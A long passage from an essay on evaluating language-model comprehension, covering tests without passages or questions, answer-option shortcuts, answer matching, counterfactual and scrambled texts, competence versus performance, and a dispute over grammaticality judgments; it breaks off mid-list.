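The classification rate looks the worst of the three only because the researchers doubled it so that a rate of 1 would mean chance. A model that guesses between "yes" and "no" is wrong half the time. The other two rates are the undoubled proportion of wrong answers.

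In the paper's best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it then had to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". Asked whether the two words rhyme, it said they don't.

To see how common such contradictions are, the researchers had nine models write examples and non-examples of the 32 concepts and later judge whether each was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32 per cent of cases, but o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, did so in under 2 per cent. (The paper again reports doubled rates, 0.64 and 0.03.)

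### Would people do better?

The results show that a correct definition is not enough to predict that these models will use a concept correctly. The study didn't test people, so it doesn't show whether the models misunderstand concepts in a way that people never do. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions and pass exams without being able to apply what they learned. If so, a correct definition does not guarantee understanding in people either, and a model that can define a concept but not use it has failed in a way that people also do. The post's author still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did.

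Mancoridis and colleagues consider whether a single definition is too weak a test. When they also required a model to classify several examples correctly before crediting it with the concept, its later success became only modestly more predictable. They also consider whether the tasks are too hard for people, and respond with a selection of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make. Because they picked these examples for that purpose, the selection doesn't show how many of the other mistakes people would also make.

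Some of the tasks look hard. For Pareto optimality, a situation in which nobody can be better off without someone else being worse off, a model had to construct a three-by-three table of payoffs with a specified number of optimal outcomes, and sometimes all the numbers had to be different. For a psychological bias, it had to write an example that showed two biases but not a third. Someone who understood the concept could fail because of these extra conditions. Results also varied widely by subject. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every game theory generation task but only 18 per cent of those on psychological biases. However, each of these figures is based on about ten answers, one per concept.

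The classification task tested whether models could identify biases such as "naive cynicism" in the writers of Reddit posts. The majority view of three psychologists counted as the correct answer, but other experts might well have disagreed with some of those answers.

All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the failure rates may not apply to the leading models of late 2026. But a later study, *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), found a related weakness when it asked models whether definitions with subtle errors were correct. One definition said that a standby element starts working when a failure occurs, but left out that the failure must be in a primary element. The paper suggests that models accept such definitions because they can fill in the missing words from background knowledge. Sometimes the problem even appeared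 in a model's reasoning, and the model still accepted the definition.

To show that it understood the text, the model has to assess the definition it was given. A model that corrects the definition without saying so may describe the concept accurately but still fail to report what the text says. The same problem could occur if a contract had an unusual clause and the model explained the usual one instead.

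### Is the ability to explain real?

GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and recognise that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme. Queloz and Beckmann regard both as real abilities and reject the suggestion that they are only a façade. They think GPT-4o failed to connect these abilities to its writing of the poem. They expect such gaps because different mechanisms inside a model may support explaining and doing, although GPT-4o's answers alone can't show whether that happened here.

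In the rhyme example, it seems more accurate to say which tasks the model could do than to say that it does or doesn't understand ABAB. Saying that it doesn't would leave its correct explanation and diagnosis unexplained, while saying that it does would lead us to expect a better poem. Similarly, a good explanation of a particular text can be evidence that the model used the text's meaning to explain it, without showing that the model will use that meaning in its next task. For example, a model might correctly explain that a contract forbids subletting and then draft a letter that offers the flat to a subtenant.

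A model's explanation of how it reached its own answer needs even more caution. Queloz and Beckmann describe a case in which Claude added 36 and 59 and, when asked how, correctly described the school method of adding the ones and carrying. Researchers who traced the computation found that Claude had instead combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit.

### Can a model write something it can't interpret?

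Peter West and colleagues, in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), proposed that models are better at producing text than at understanding it, compared with people. If *g* is performance at generating and *u* performance at understanding, their hypothesis for a task *t* is

**if *g*(human, *t*) = *g*(model, *t*), then *u*(human, *t*) − *u*(model, *t*) > ε**

where ε is a reasonably large margin. In other words, a person who writes as well as the model should understand considerably more.

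"The Generative AI Paradox" compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, covering tasks such as dialogue and reading comprehension. On each dataset, models and people either wrote a response or chose the right one from a list. On 10 of the 13, at least one of the models beat people at writing but did worse at choosing. Scores for choosing depended heavily on how difficult the wrong options were. GPT-4 chose the right summary of a news article every time when the wrong summaries were about something else, but only 19 per cent of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways.

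West and colleagues also asked the models about texts they had just written. For example, a model wrote an article from a summary, then had to pick the summary that best fitted the article. The models often made mistakes, and people who read the same texts did better. The researchers assumed that people could answer such questions about their own writing almost perfectly, but didn't test this.

Later work shows the reverse gap, in which a model can confirm a fact that it cannot state. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight small models on invented facts, including one that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models could confirm that Hoibalbali was the cure before they could name it. With further training on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to name the cure before they lost the ability to confirm it.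 GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern with real facts such as old basketball scores.

After the researchers trained the models on a changed version of a fact, the models gave only the new answer to an open question. But when asked about each answer, they confirmed both the old one and the new one. A tester who used only one kind of question would have missed the contradiction.

These results don't refute West and colleagues, who compared models with people. Davidson and colleagues compared two abilities of the same model, and they tested facts that the models had learned in training, while many of West and colleagues' questions were about a text in the prompt. *GuessBench* (2025) tested models with pictures and found a gap in the direction that West and colleagues' hypothesis suggests. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 80 per cent of the time at generating an image of a given object built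 in the game Minecraft, but identified only 40 per cent of such builds made by others.

Generating can be easier because the model can choose among many acceptable outputs, which has little to do with understanding. To build a castle in Minecraft, it can pick a design it does well, but to identify someone else's castle, it has to cope with that builder's choices and find the one right answer. Writing an article from a summary allows similar freedom, while a question about the article may depend on a single detail. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, and then, when questioned about the story, answered that they had sketched only one design.

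## What do correct answers about a text show?

Someone who had never read the lobster story could easily answer two of the four questions that SAM answered about it, because people go to restaurants to eat and pay the bill so that they can leave. The question about the menu is harder to answer without the story, because in another restaurant the waiter might have handed over the menu.

A right answer can come from general knowledge, from hints in the question or the answer options, or from other questions on the same test. Reading researchers have known this for decades from giving people reading tests without the passages.

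### People who answer without the passage

In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) gave college students reading questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, without the passages. The students scored well above chance. Those with high verbal SAT scores did better than the rest, and questions that were hard with the passage tended to be hard without it. They concluded that the SAT reading task measures, to a substantial degree, things unrelated to reading comprehension.

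In *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, Powers and Wilson (1993) gave able students at eight secondary schools SAT reading questions without the passages, then asked about their strategies. The students most often looked for answers that fitted the other questions, or pieced together the theme of the missing passage from the whole set, and these strategies worked better than the others. Education Week (1994) reported that the researchers compared 350 students who lacked the passages with 10,000 who had them, and that the gap was as large as 21 percentage points on some questions. The passages may have helped more than this gap suggests, because Powers and Wilson had chosen students with strong verbal skills.

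Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, defended the SAT. They found that people guess better when they can see more questions about the same missing passage, so part of their success without the passage comes from seeing the questions together. They also argued that searching for a coherent theme is part of ordinary reading, which would explain why the same people do well with and without the passage. According to *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, a reply from Katz's group, Freedle and Kostin had earlier reported that features of the passage sometimes explained more than half of the variation in question difficulty for people who had the passage. If so, people use the passage when they have it, even though they could answer some questions correctly without it.

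Freedle and Kostin thought better evidence would come from checking whether people who answer well have formed a coherent representation of the text. Sorrells and Britton (1997) tried something close to this with 347 Air Force recruits in *An Improved Measure Of Reading Skill*. The recruits read 16 passages, answered multiple-choice questions and took a second test on how the main concepts in each passage were related. The researchers scored the second test against experts' responses and found that the two tests measured very similar things. This is mildly reassuring, but a recruit who already knew the subject would have had an advantage on both tests.

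The problem is more serious when clinicians use a reading test for diagnosis. In the Gray Oral Reading Test, a child reads a passage aloud, and an examiner then reads out multiple-choice questions about it. *Reading Comprehension Tests Vary in the Skills They Assess* (Keenan, Betjemann and Olson, 2008) describes a 2006 study by Keenan and Betjemann in which people answered most of the questions with above-chance accuracy without the passages. Among people who did read the passages, the best predictor of a correct answer was how easy the question was to answer without reading, and the accuracy of their reading was a weaker predictor.

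In *"Passageless" Administration of the Nelson–Denny Reading Comprehension Test* (Ready, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2013), people working without the passages did better than chance on 56 of the 65 questions, and answered about 16 of them correctly more than three quarters of the time. Children with a reading disorder did as well as other children on questions that didn't need the passage, but worse on questions that did. A test with too few questions that need the passage can therefore fail to detect the disorder.

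Ready and colleagues tested 115 students on the Nelson–Denny, one of the few reading tests for adults. Each version has 38 questions with five options, so guessing would give about 8 right answers. Without the passages, the students averaged 16 or 17. Those with high verbal comprehension scores got 18 or 19, and those with average or lower scores got 13 or 14. Someone with a reading disorder could therefore still get a respectable score if they had a wide vocabulary and a lot of general knowledge.

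It is possible to write questions that require the text, though. *PoTeC* (2025), a collection of eye-movement recordings from people reading German texts, tested its comprehension questions on people who had not read the texts. They got close to 25 per cent right, the rate expected from guessing among four options, and did clearly worse than the readers.

### Models without the passage

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require*, ran the same kind of experiment on reading tests for computers. They trained systems with real questions and meaningless passages, and then with real passages and questions that belonged to other passages. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

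| Test | Passage and question | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's books, missing verb | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Children's books, missing name | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD (with credit for partly right answers) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

In the children's book tests, a system reads twenty sentences of a story and picks the word missing from the next sentence from ten candidates. For verbs, it did slightly better without the story, presumably because the rest of the sentence makes some verbs more likely. In Who-did-What, it has to find the name missing from a news report using another report on the same event. It was right more than half the time without a relevant question, and Kaushik and Lipton suspect that it had memorised facts about particular people. The CNN test replaces all names with anonymous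 labels to prevent this, and removing either the text or the relevant question lowered the score much more there.

Kaushik and Lipton single out SQuAD as unusually well designed. A system has to mark the answer in a paragraph from an encyclopedia article, and the system they tested got almost no questions right without the paragraph. But that system had learned little from anything except SQuAD's training questions. A current language model was probably trained on the same articles, and may be able to answer many of the questions without the paragraph. The no-text score depends on the model as well as the test, so testers have to measure it again for each new model.

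It can change how good a result looks. GPT-4 scored 93 per cent on the short stories that Shultz and colleagues gave it, with yes-or-no questions. Whether that is impressive depends on how many of those questions GPT-4 could answer without the stories. One way to adjust for this is to look only at the questions it would otherwise have missed:

**share gained from the text = (score with text − score without text) / (100 − score without text)**

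If GPT-4 would have got 50 per cent by guessing, the stories gave it 43 of the 50 points still available, or 86 per cent. If sensible assumptions about everyday life would have got it 80 per cent, they gave it 13 of 20, or 65 per cent. (The formula assumes that having the text never turns a right answer into a wrong one.)

### Answering from the options alone

Multiple-choice questions give a model extra information, because the right answer is always among the options. Balepur and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of three well-known tests and gave 12 models only the options, without the questions. The tests have no passages, so the models had no other text to use. All the models scored well above chance. GPT-5 picked the right option 55.7 per cent of the time on ARC, a school science test where most questions have four options.

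This makes each right answer weak evidence that a model used the question. Suppose a model that understands the question is right 95 per cent of the time, and one that uses only the options is right as often as GPT-5 was. It then takes 13 right answers to independent questions to raise the odds that the model understands them a thousandfold. If using only the options succeeded just 5 per cent of the time, 3 right answers would be enough.

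In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested how much information the answer options contain by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose the right answer without seeing the question.

| Test | Guessing | Trained on options alone |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
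| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |

Some of these tests are repaired versions of older ones. In the first version of TruthfulQA, a model could often find the right answer by picking the odd one out among four options. The second version has only two options, which rules out that trick but evidently not others. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, and a language model wrote many of the extra ones. The extra options lowered the score expected from guessing by 15 points, but the trained model still did slightly better than on MMLU. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, a commonsense test, and the trained model scored 93 per cent on it, compared with 87 per cent on the original.

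However, these figures show what a model can learn from the options when trained to, and models may not normally do this. Without that training, the same small model got 23 per cent on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues also point out that a model given the question need not use such clues.

### Does it matter how a model guesses?

Balepur and colleagues disagree with the usual view that answering correctly without seeing the question is a fault. They read 180 pieces of reasoning that three models had written before choosing an ARC answer from the options alone. Some of the reasoning was shallow. One model picked 1.5 as the "messiest" number because it was the only value with a 5 in it. More often the models recalled facts about the options, threw out false ones, looked for what the options had in common or tried to guess the question. When a model guessed the question,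 its guess matched the meaning of the real one 83 per cent of the time if it chose the right answer and 9 per cent of the time if it chose a wrong one. On MMLU the figures were 77 and 13 per cent.

Working out a hidden question from its four answer options takes some knowledge of science. Students with partial knowledge do something similar in exams, and Powers and Wilson's students worked out whole passages they hadn't seen.

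Still, the gap between 83 and 9 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a model picks an option for a bad reason and then makes up a question to suit it. The made-up question has a good chance of resembling the real one if the option happens to be right, and almost none if it is wrong. The same gap would therefore appear even if guessing the question had played no part in the choice. Balepur and colleagues, who call the written reasoning "soft evidence", checked it in several ways. For example, another model could usually tell from the reasoning which option the first had chosen, and the reasoning mentioned clues that the researchers had planted. But they also found that models mostly gave the same answers with and without reasoning, which is consistent with some of the reasoning coming after the choice.

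*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea into a tool for checking tests. The tool marks a question as having a shortcut only if models can pick the right option without seeing the question and also guess the missing question incorrectly. On TruthfulQA, models could solve 83 per cent of the sampled questions from the options alone, but the tool marked only 6 per cent as having shortcuts. Removing the marked questions from 12 tests did not change the ranking of ten models.

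The drop from 83 to 6 depends on the same assumption about made-up questions. *BenchMarker* also found 47 per cent of TruthfulQA's questions online, so a model that seems to infer a question may be remembering it. A model also does the judging. Its verdicts on shortcuts matched human verdicts 82 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for always answering "no shortcut".

The comprehension claim depends on whether the model uses the question when it has it, and little on whether the guess was clever. A tester can check whether the model uses the question by changing it and keeping the options, the same method used with premises in natural language inference.

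Balepur and colleagues discuss an ARC question that asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle, which was wrong. A tester could instead keep the original options and ask which of them keeps food cold. A model that answers "car engine" to the first question and "refrigerator" to the second has used the question both times, even if the first answer was easy to guess from the options.

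Some models may make little use of the question itself when answering hard multiple-choice questions. Without reasoning, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about as well on SuperGPQA's graduate-level questions when given only the answer options as when given the full question. Seeing the full question helped them noticeably more when they reasoned first.

### Answers without options

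Chandak and colleagues prefer to remove the answer options from multiple-choice questions. They point out that a model answering freely has to produce any correct answer itself, while a model taking a multiple-choice test only has to distinguish a correct answer from a few wrong ones. They give an example from MMLU-Pro that DeepSeek-V3 gets right with the options and wrong without them.

Test makers have preferred multiple choice because free answers are hard to grade. A correct answer can take many forms, and overlap in wording with a reference answer is a poor measure of correctness, as it is for translations. Chandak and colleagues propose having a second model compare the free answer with the reference answer, a method they call answer matching. The second model only has to judge whether the two answers are equivalent, which it can do without being able to solve the problem.

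They tested this on difficult mathematics problems, where a program can check free answers by fixed rules. They measured how well each grading method agreed with the program, using Scott's π, which corrects for chance:

**π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

If two graders each mark half the answers as correct, they agree half the time by chance. Agreement of 63 per cent then gives a π of 0.26, and agreement of 98.5 per cent gives 0.97.

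| How the answers were graded | π |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges the free answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| A 1.7-billion-parameter model matches it to the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matches it to the reference | 0.98 |

In 85 per cent of the disagreements in the first row, the model chose the right option but could not produce the right answer by itself.

Answer matching only works for questions with one correct answer or a short list of correct answers. "Which of the following is a mammal?" makes no sense without the options. The task of drawing a network that contains a loop has endless right answers, and checking for a loop is easier than comparing the drawing with a reference.

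Adding more wrong options is a less promising fix. *BenchMarker* estimates that 10 per cent of questions in MMLU have a correct option marked as wrong, compared with 22 per cent in MMLU-Pro, which added more options. One MMLU-Pro question asks how much an element's atomic number changes when it emits certain particles. The official answer is "zero", and one of the added options marked as wrong is "does not change".

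Removing the answer options from a reading test solves only part of the problem, because people can still answer some questions from general knowledge. For example, anyone who has eaten in a restaurant can answer "Why did John pay the bill?" without reading the text.

### Passages that contradict what the model knows

A tester can write a story for which general knowledge suggests the wrong answer instead of the right one. Suppose John goes to a restaurant where customers pay at the door. He hands over his money, sits down, eats his lobster and leaves. Did he pay before or after his meal? The correct answer is "before", but someone who relies on what usually happens instead of using the story will answer "after".

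Suppose a model reads a story in which a customer pays at the door of a restaurant, and is then asked whether the customer paid before or after eating. A model that ignores the story will probably get the answer wrong, so a correct answer is evidence that the model used the story. The same question about an ordinary restaurant provides little evidence, because the right answer is "after", which a model would probably give whether or not it used the story.

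Passages about made-up people and places also help, since a model cannot have learned the colour of an imaginary person's house in training. But it could still guess the colour without the text. When a passage contradicts facts the model learned in training, relying on those facts favours a wrong answer, so a right answer is stronger evidence that the model used the passage.

A reader may take an implausible statement for a mistake and silently correct it, as some models did with faulty definitions of software terms. The tester should therefore ask what happened in the story, so that a model has no reason to answer from general knowledge. Even then, a right answer is easier to interpret than a wrong one, because a model that answers wrongly may have understood the statement but treated it as false.

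The test should also include a version of the story in which John pays after the meal. Otherwise a model could get every question right by always giving the less likely answer.

A right answer to such a pair comes from the text, but perhaps from only a small part of it. If the story contains the sentence "John paid before his meal", a program could match "his meal" in the question to the same words in the sentence and copy the word in front of them, "before".

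### Questions that share no words with the text

This kind of copying is a particular worry in tests of long inputs. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the tester hides a sentence in a very long text and asks about it. Suppose the text describes a dinner party and the hidden sentence is "Marta eats nothing that comes from an animal." If the question is "Who eats nothing that comes from an animal?", any word processor's search function can find the answer. A high score shows that the model can locate a string of words in a long input, which is useful but is a small part of understanding the input.

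A long text does not guarantee that a model has to use much of it. Kaushik and Lipton gave one of their systems only the last of the twenty sentences in each children's book passage. Its accuracy on missing verbs fell from 48.8 to 45.0 per cent, while its accuracy on missing prepositions rose from 34.1 to 37.9. The largest loss was on common nouns, from 31.6 to 24.8. The system was weak, and a better one might have benefited more from the other nineteen sentences, but someone who judged the test by the length of its passages would have overestimated how much of the text a model needed to use.

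A better question about the dinner party is "Which guest would have turned down the omelette?", because it shares no words with the hidden sentence. To connect the two, a model has to know that omelettes contain eggs and that eggs come from animals. NoLiMa, a test of long inputs, uses questions of this kind. The tester can also plant a sentence that shares a word with the question, such as "Olga asked the cook about the omelette." A model that looks for matching words will then answer "Olga".

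Even without shared words, a model might answer by association, since omelettes, animals and diets often come up together. A contrast pair makes this harder. The hidden sentence could be "Marta eats nothing that comes from an animal, and Paul eats nothing that comes from a plant." The other version swaps the names. Both versions contain the same words, but Marta turns down the omelette in the first and Paul in the second. A rule that picks the last name before the word "animal" would get both right, so the tester should also ask who would have turned down the salad, which the rule gets wrong in both versions.

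The no-text score is still worth measuring. If the account of the party mentions ten guests, a model that knows only their names will guess right about one time in ten. If it mentions three, the model will guess right about one time in three, so a right answer is much weaker evidence that it understood the text, no matter how many pages it had to search.

To separate finding from understanding, a tester can ask the model a question about a sentence hidden in a long text, and ask it again with only that sentence as input. A model that answers correctly both times was able to find the sentence and use it. If it succeeds only with the short input, the long text caused the difficulty, since the question and the sentence were the same.

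### Text that people can hardly read

Models can also receive text that is almost unreadable to people. If someone shuffles the letters within each word, "The hostess gave John a menu" might become "eht sotsseh vgea hnJo a unem". A person can work this out, but a whole page of it would be tedious to read. The text is hard for a language model for a different reason, because shuffling the letters changes the tokens the model receives.

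Restoring the original text gives little evidence that the model took in the content, because a program with a word list could do it one word at a time, without tracking who gave the menu to whom. That evidence has to come mostly from the model's answers to questions, so its score on the same questions without the text matters even more than usual.

Suppose a model takes two tests on the same texts, one with multiple-choice questions and one with free answers, and gets these scores (the figures are invented):

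| | Multiple choice | Free answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 90% | 85% |
| Scrambled text | 70% | 60% |
| No text | 65% | 10% |

On the face of it, the model coped better with scrambled text in the multiple-choice test. It scored higher there and kept 78 per cent of its original score, compared with 71 per cent for free answers. But most of that score never depended on the text. To see how much of the text's contribution survived the scrambling, the tester can adapt the formula that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used for deleted words, with the no-text score in place of chance:

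**share of the benefit kept = (scrambled − no text) / (ordinary − no text)**

This is 5/25, or 20 per cent, for multiple choice and 50/75, or 67 per cent, for free answers. After the subtraction, the multiple-choice scores suggest that the model got very little from the scrambled text, while the free answers suggest that it got a good deal. Without the subtraction, the multiple-choice scores might suggest that the model reads scrambled text rather well.

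Both results can be right. The multiple-choice questions that a model cannot answer without the text may be about fine details, and scrambling the text may destroy those details first. To find out, the tester would have to compare the questions one by one.

Even the gain over the no-text score may come from a few recognisable words. A model that makes out "hostess", "John" and "menu" can guess the rest from what happens in restaurants. For a stricter comparison, the tester can give the model the passage's unscrambled words in alphabetical order: "a, gave, hostess, John, menu, the". This list doesn't show who gave what to whom. If the model does no better with the scrambled passage than with the list, it probably recovered only the vocabulary from the passage.

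Scrambling a second sentence, "John gave the hostess a menu", also helps if each word is scrambled the same way as before. The two inputs then contain the same scrambled words in different places. A model that answers "the hostess" to one and "John" to the other has used the word order, because general knowledge about restaurants cannot explain the different answers.

A program can produce unreadable text by starting with a readable sentence and changing it piece by piece, keeping the changes that leave a model's response much the same. No reader can check what the resulting text means, so the tester has to judge the model's answers by whether they fit the original sentence.

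If the program used the tester's questions during the search, correct answers may also arise because it found a string that pushes the model towards those particular answers without conveying the rest of the sentence. The tester should therefore write new questions after the search has finished, including some whose answers would change if the hostess and John changed places. It also helps to give the string to a model that played no part in the search. If that model can answer the new questions with the string but not without it, the search has probably preserved some of the sentence's meaning.

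## What does a wrong answer show?

A wrong answer, like a right one, can have more than one explanation. For example, a tester shows a model the sentence "The hostess gave John a menu" and asks who handed over the menu, with "1" for the hostess and "2" for John. If the model answers "2", it may have misread the sentence, or it may have read it correctly and mixed up the numbers.

### Competence and performance

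Linguists and psychologists distinguish what a system can do (competence) from what it does under particular test conditions (performance). In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without being competent, and a student who panics may fail an exam on a subject she knows well. Psychologists allow for both possibilities when they study people. Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers who study language models nearly always check whether a model succeeded without being competent, but seldom whether a competent model failed for some other reason.

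The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that the distinction between competence and performance doesn't apply to language models. A person who misreads a complicated sentence can take more time and read it again. A model's next-word probabilities depend only on its parameters and the text so far, so Katzir thinks a failure must be a failure of competence. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) point out that a model may get the answer right once the prompt includes a few worked examples or lets it write out its reasoning. Its parameters haven't changed, so the original test missed something the model could do.

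### What can get in the way

A model can give a wrong answer because the task demands something unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, turning sums into stories makes an addition test depend on reading too, while using larger numbers only makes the addition harder. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

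A model may also fail because it can't do enough computation before answering. If it has to answer at once, it can do only a limited amount, and writing out intermediate steps lets it do more. In one experiment, researchers built a model that can repeat part of its internal processing before it produces a word. They gave it a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars to make lamps, but needs larger jars because "the ____ were too big". With the same prompt each time, the model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

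Changing a test to remove one obstacle for a model can create another. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) describes a comprehension test that told models to answer in one word, because one-word answers had suited them better than longer ones on an earlier test. But this instruction prevents a model that doesn't reason privately before answering from working through a difficult sentence in writing.

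The remaining obstacle is interference from other mechanisms in the model. Researchers found it in a small network they had trained to add numbers on a cycle, like hours on a clock. The network memorised the training sums and then developed a general method, but for a while the memorised answers still caused errors on new sums. Queloz and Beckmann describe language models that balanced parentheses incorrectly because unreliable mechanisms overrode reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones could raise accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 per cent.

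Whether a wrong answer counts against understanding depends on where the model failed. If it worked out that the hostess gave the menu and then mixed up the numbers, it understood the sentence but failed to report what it understood. If it ran out of computation before working out who gave what to whom, it didn't understand this sentence, though it may be able to understand others like it.

### Two biases

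Millière and Rathkopf call it "auxiliary oversight" to assume that a failure always shows a lack of competence, without considering such obstacles. They call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a model lacks real competence if it succeeds by a method that people don't use. Claude's unusual way of adding 36 and 59 is one such method, and they would judge it by whether it works for sums in general.

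Millière and Rathkopf think research has to start from human abilities, but should treat them as a guide to what to look for and not as a requirement. This seems right, even if people are the only clear example of a system that understands language. An unfamiliar method does make testing harder, though. Teachers know where children who carry digits tend to make mistakes, and can choose questions that check for them. A method that people don't use may fail on questions no teacher would think to ask.

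### Asking a model or measuring its probabilities

Hu and Levy compared two ways to test whether a model has learned a point of grammar. One is to ask it, for instance, which of two sentences is better English. The other is to measure the probability that the model assigns to each sentence, which is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens. In logarithms, the product becomes a sum:

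**log P(sentence) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + log P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …**

A model that has learned the rule should assign a higher probability to "Every child has studied" than to "Every child have studied". This comparison doesn't require the model to understand a question or the phrase "better English".

Hu and Levy tested six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families on grammar, on predicting words and on choosing plausible endings (an archer releases an arrow, not an interview). Measuring the models' probabilities nearly always gave better results than asking them questions. The less a question resembled next-word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the probabilities. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure to answer such questions is not conclusive evidence that it hasn't learned a linguistic rule.

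In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) asked whether such demands affect some models more than others, as they affect younger children more than older ones. They tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For word prediction and grammar, they compared asking the model directly with measuring the probabilities it assigned. For number patterns and trick questions, they compared having it write an answer with having it choose one from a list. The second, easier method in each pair usually gave higher scores. The difference tended to shrink as models grew, and this trend was statistically significant in every area except the trick questions. When they tested one model at ten points in its training, its abilities also appeared earlier with the easier method.

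None of these models had been trained to follow instructions, so questions were an especially unfamiliar format for them. Current leading models are far larger and have had a lot of this training, so this obstacle probably matters less for them. This is hard to check because the companies that run them often don't let outsiders see the models' probabilities.

A model may also give the correct sentence a higher probability for reasons other than understanding. "Child has" is more common than "child have", so a program that only counted neighbouring words would prefer the correct sentence. "The keys to the cabinet are" is a better test, because the subject is plural but the noun nearest the verb is singular.

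### A dispute over grammar

The choice between the two methods was central to a dispute over whether models know English grammar. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models whether 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, were grammatically correct, asking about each one ten times. The models were right 57 per cent of the time, and 75 per cent of their answers were "yes". None did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. On average, about two of a model's ten answers to a sentence differed from its more frequent answer. Eighty native speakers who judged the same sentences were more accurate and more consistent.

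Dentella and colleagues argued that models don't get tired or distracted, so their judgments should be at least as stable as people's. But they ran the models at default settings, which include some randomness, so we should expect some variation in the answers. The randomness doesn't explain the errors, since the pattern was much the same when they counted only each model's most frequent answer to each sentence.

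In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied that the test also required knowledge of what "grammatically correct" means. They paired each sentence with a new one that differed only in the point of grammar, and compared the probabilities that two of the original models assigned to each pair. The models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability all or nearly all of the time for every construction except one, on which people had also done worse than chance. Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key. It marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but people accepted such sentences 43 per cent of the time.

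They noticed that people had chosen between two keys while the models had answered freely, so they gave the models the same two options. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in one of the two original models they retested, but both still scored close to chance. The open format may therefore explain much of that model's bias, but not its low score. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the people on the original answer key.

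In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that this replaced absolute judgments of single sentences with relative judgments of pairs. People can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without seeing a corrected version. If probability reflected grammaticality, some probability cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they found classified only about 60 per cent of the sentences correctly.

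A small example with invented figures shows how a model can get every pair right without such a cut-off. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a sentence's probability, so higher surprisal means a less likely sentence.

| Sentence | Surprisal |
|---|---|
| Every child has studied. | 20 |
| Every child have studied. | 28 |
| Every falconer has dithered. | 45 |
| Every falconer have dithered. | 53 |

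In both pairs, the mistake adds 8 to the surprisal. But unusual words add much more, so any cut-off misclassifies at least one of the four sentences. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) derives this kind of overlap from a simple theory of how people produce text, and confirms it with 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. So we should expect no cut-off to work even if the model has learned the grammar.

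Both sides seem to be partly right. The models' probabilities reflected many rules of grammar, but the models couldn't reliably tell a user whether a sentence was correct, which mattered to someone who wanted them to check an essay. Later models did better. *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024) found that ChatGPT-4 gave more consistent answers than ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard, though all three were still less consistent on ungrammatical sentences than on grammatical ones.

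### Reading while doing sums

Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, added an obstacle on purpose to see what kind of mistakes it would cause. They used plausible sentences such as "The bartender blended the cocktail" and implausible ones such as "The cocktail blended the bartender", each followed by two more statements about other people. The models then answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether the bartender blended the cocktail. There were three conditions:

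- The model read the sentence and answered the question.
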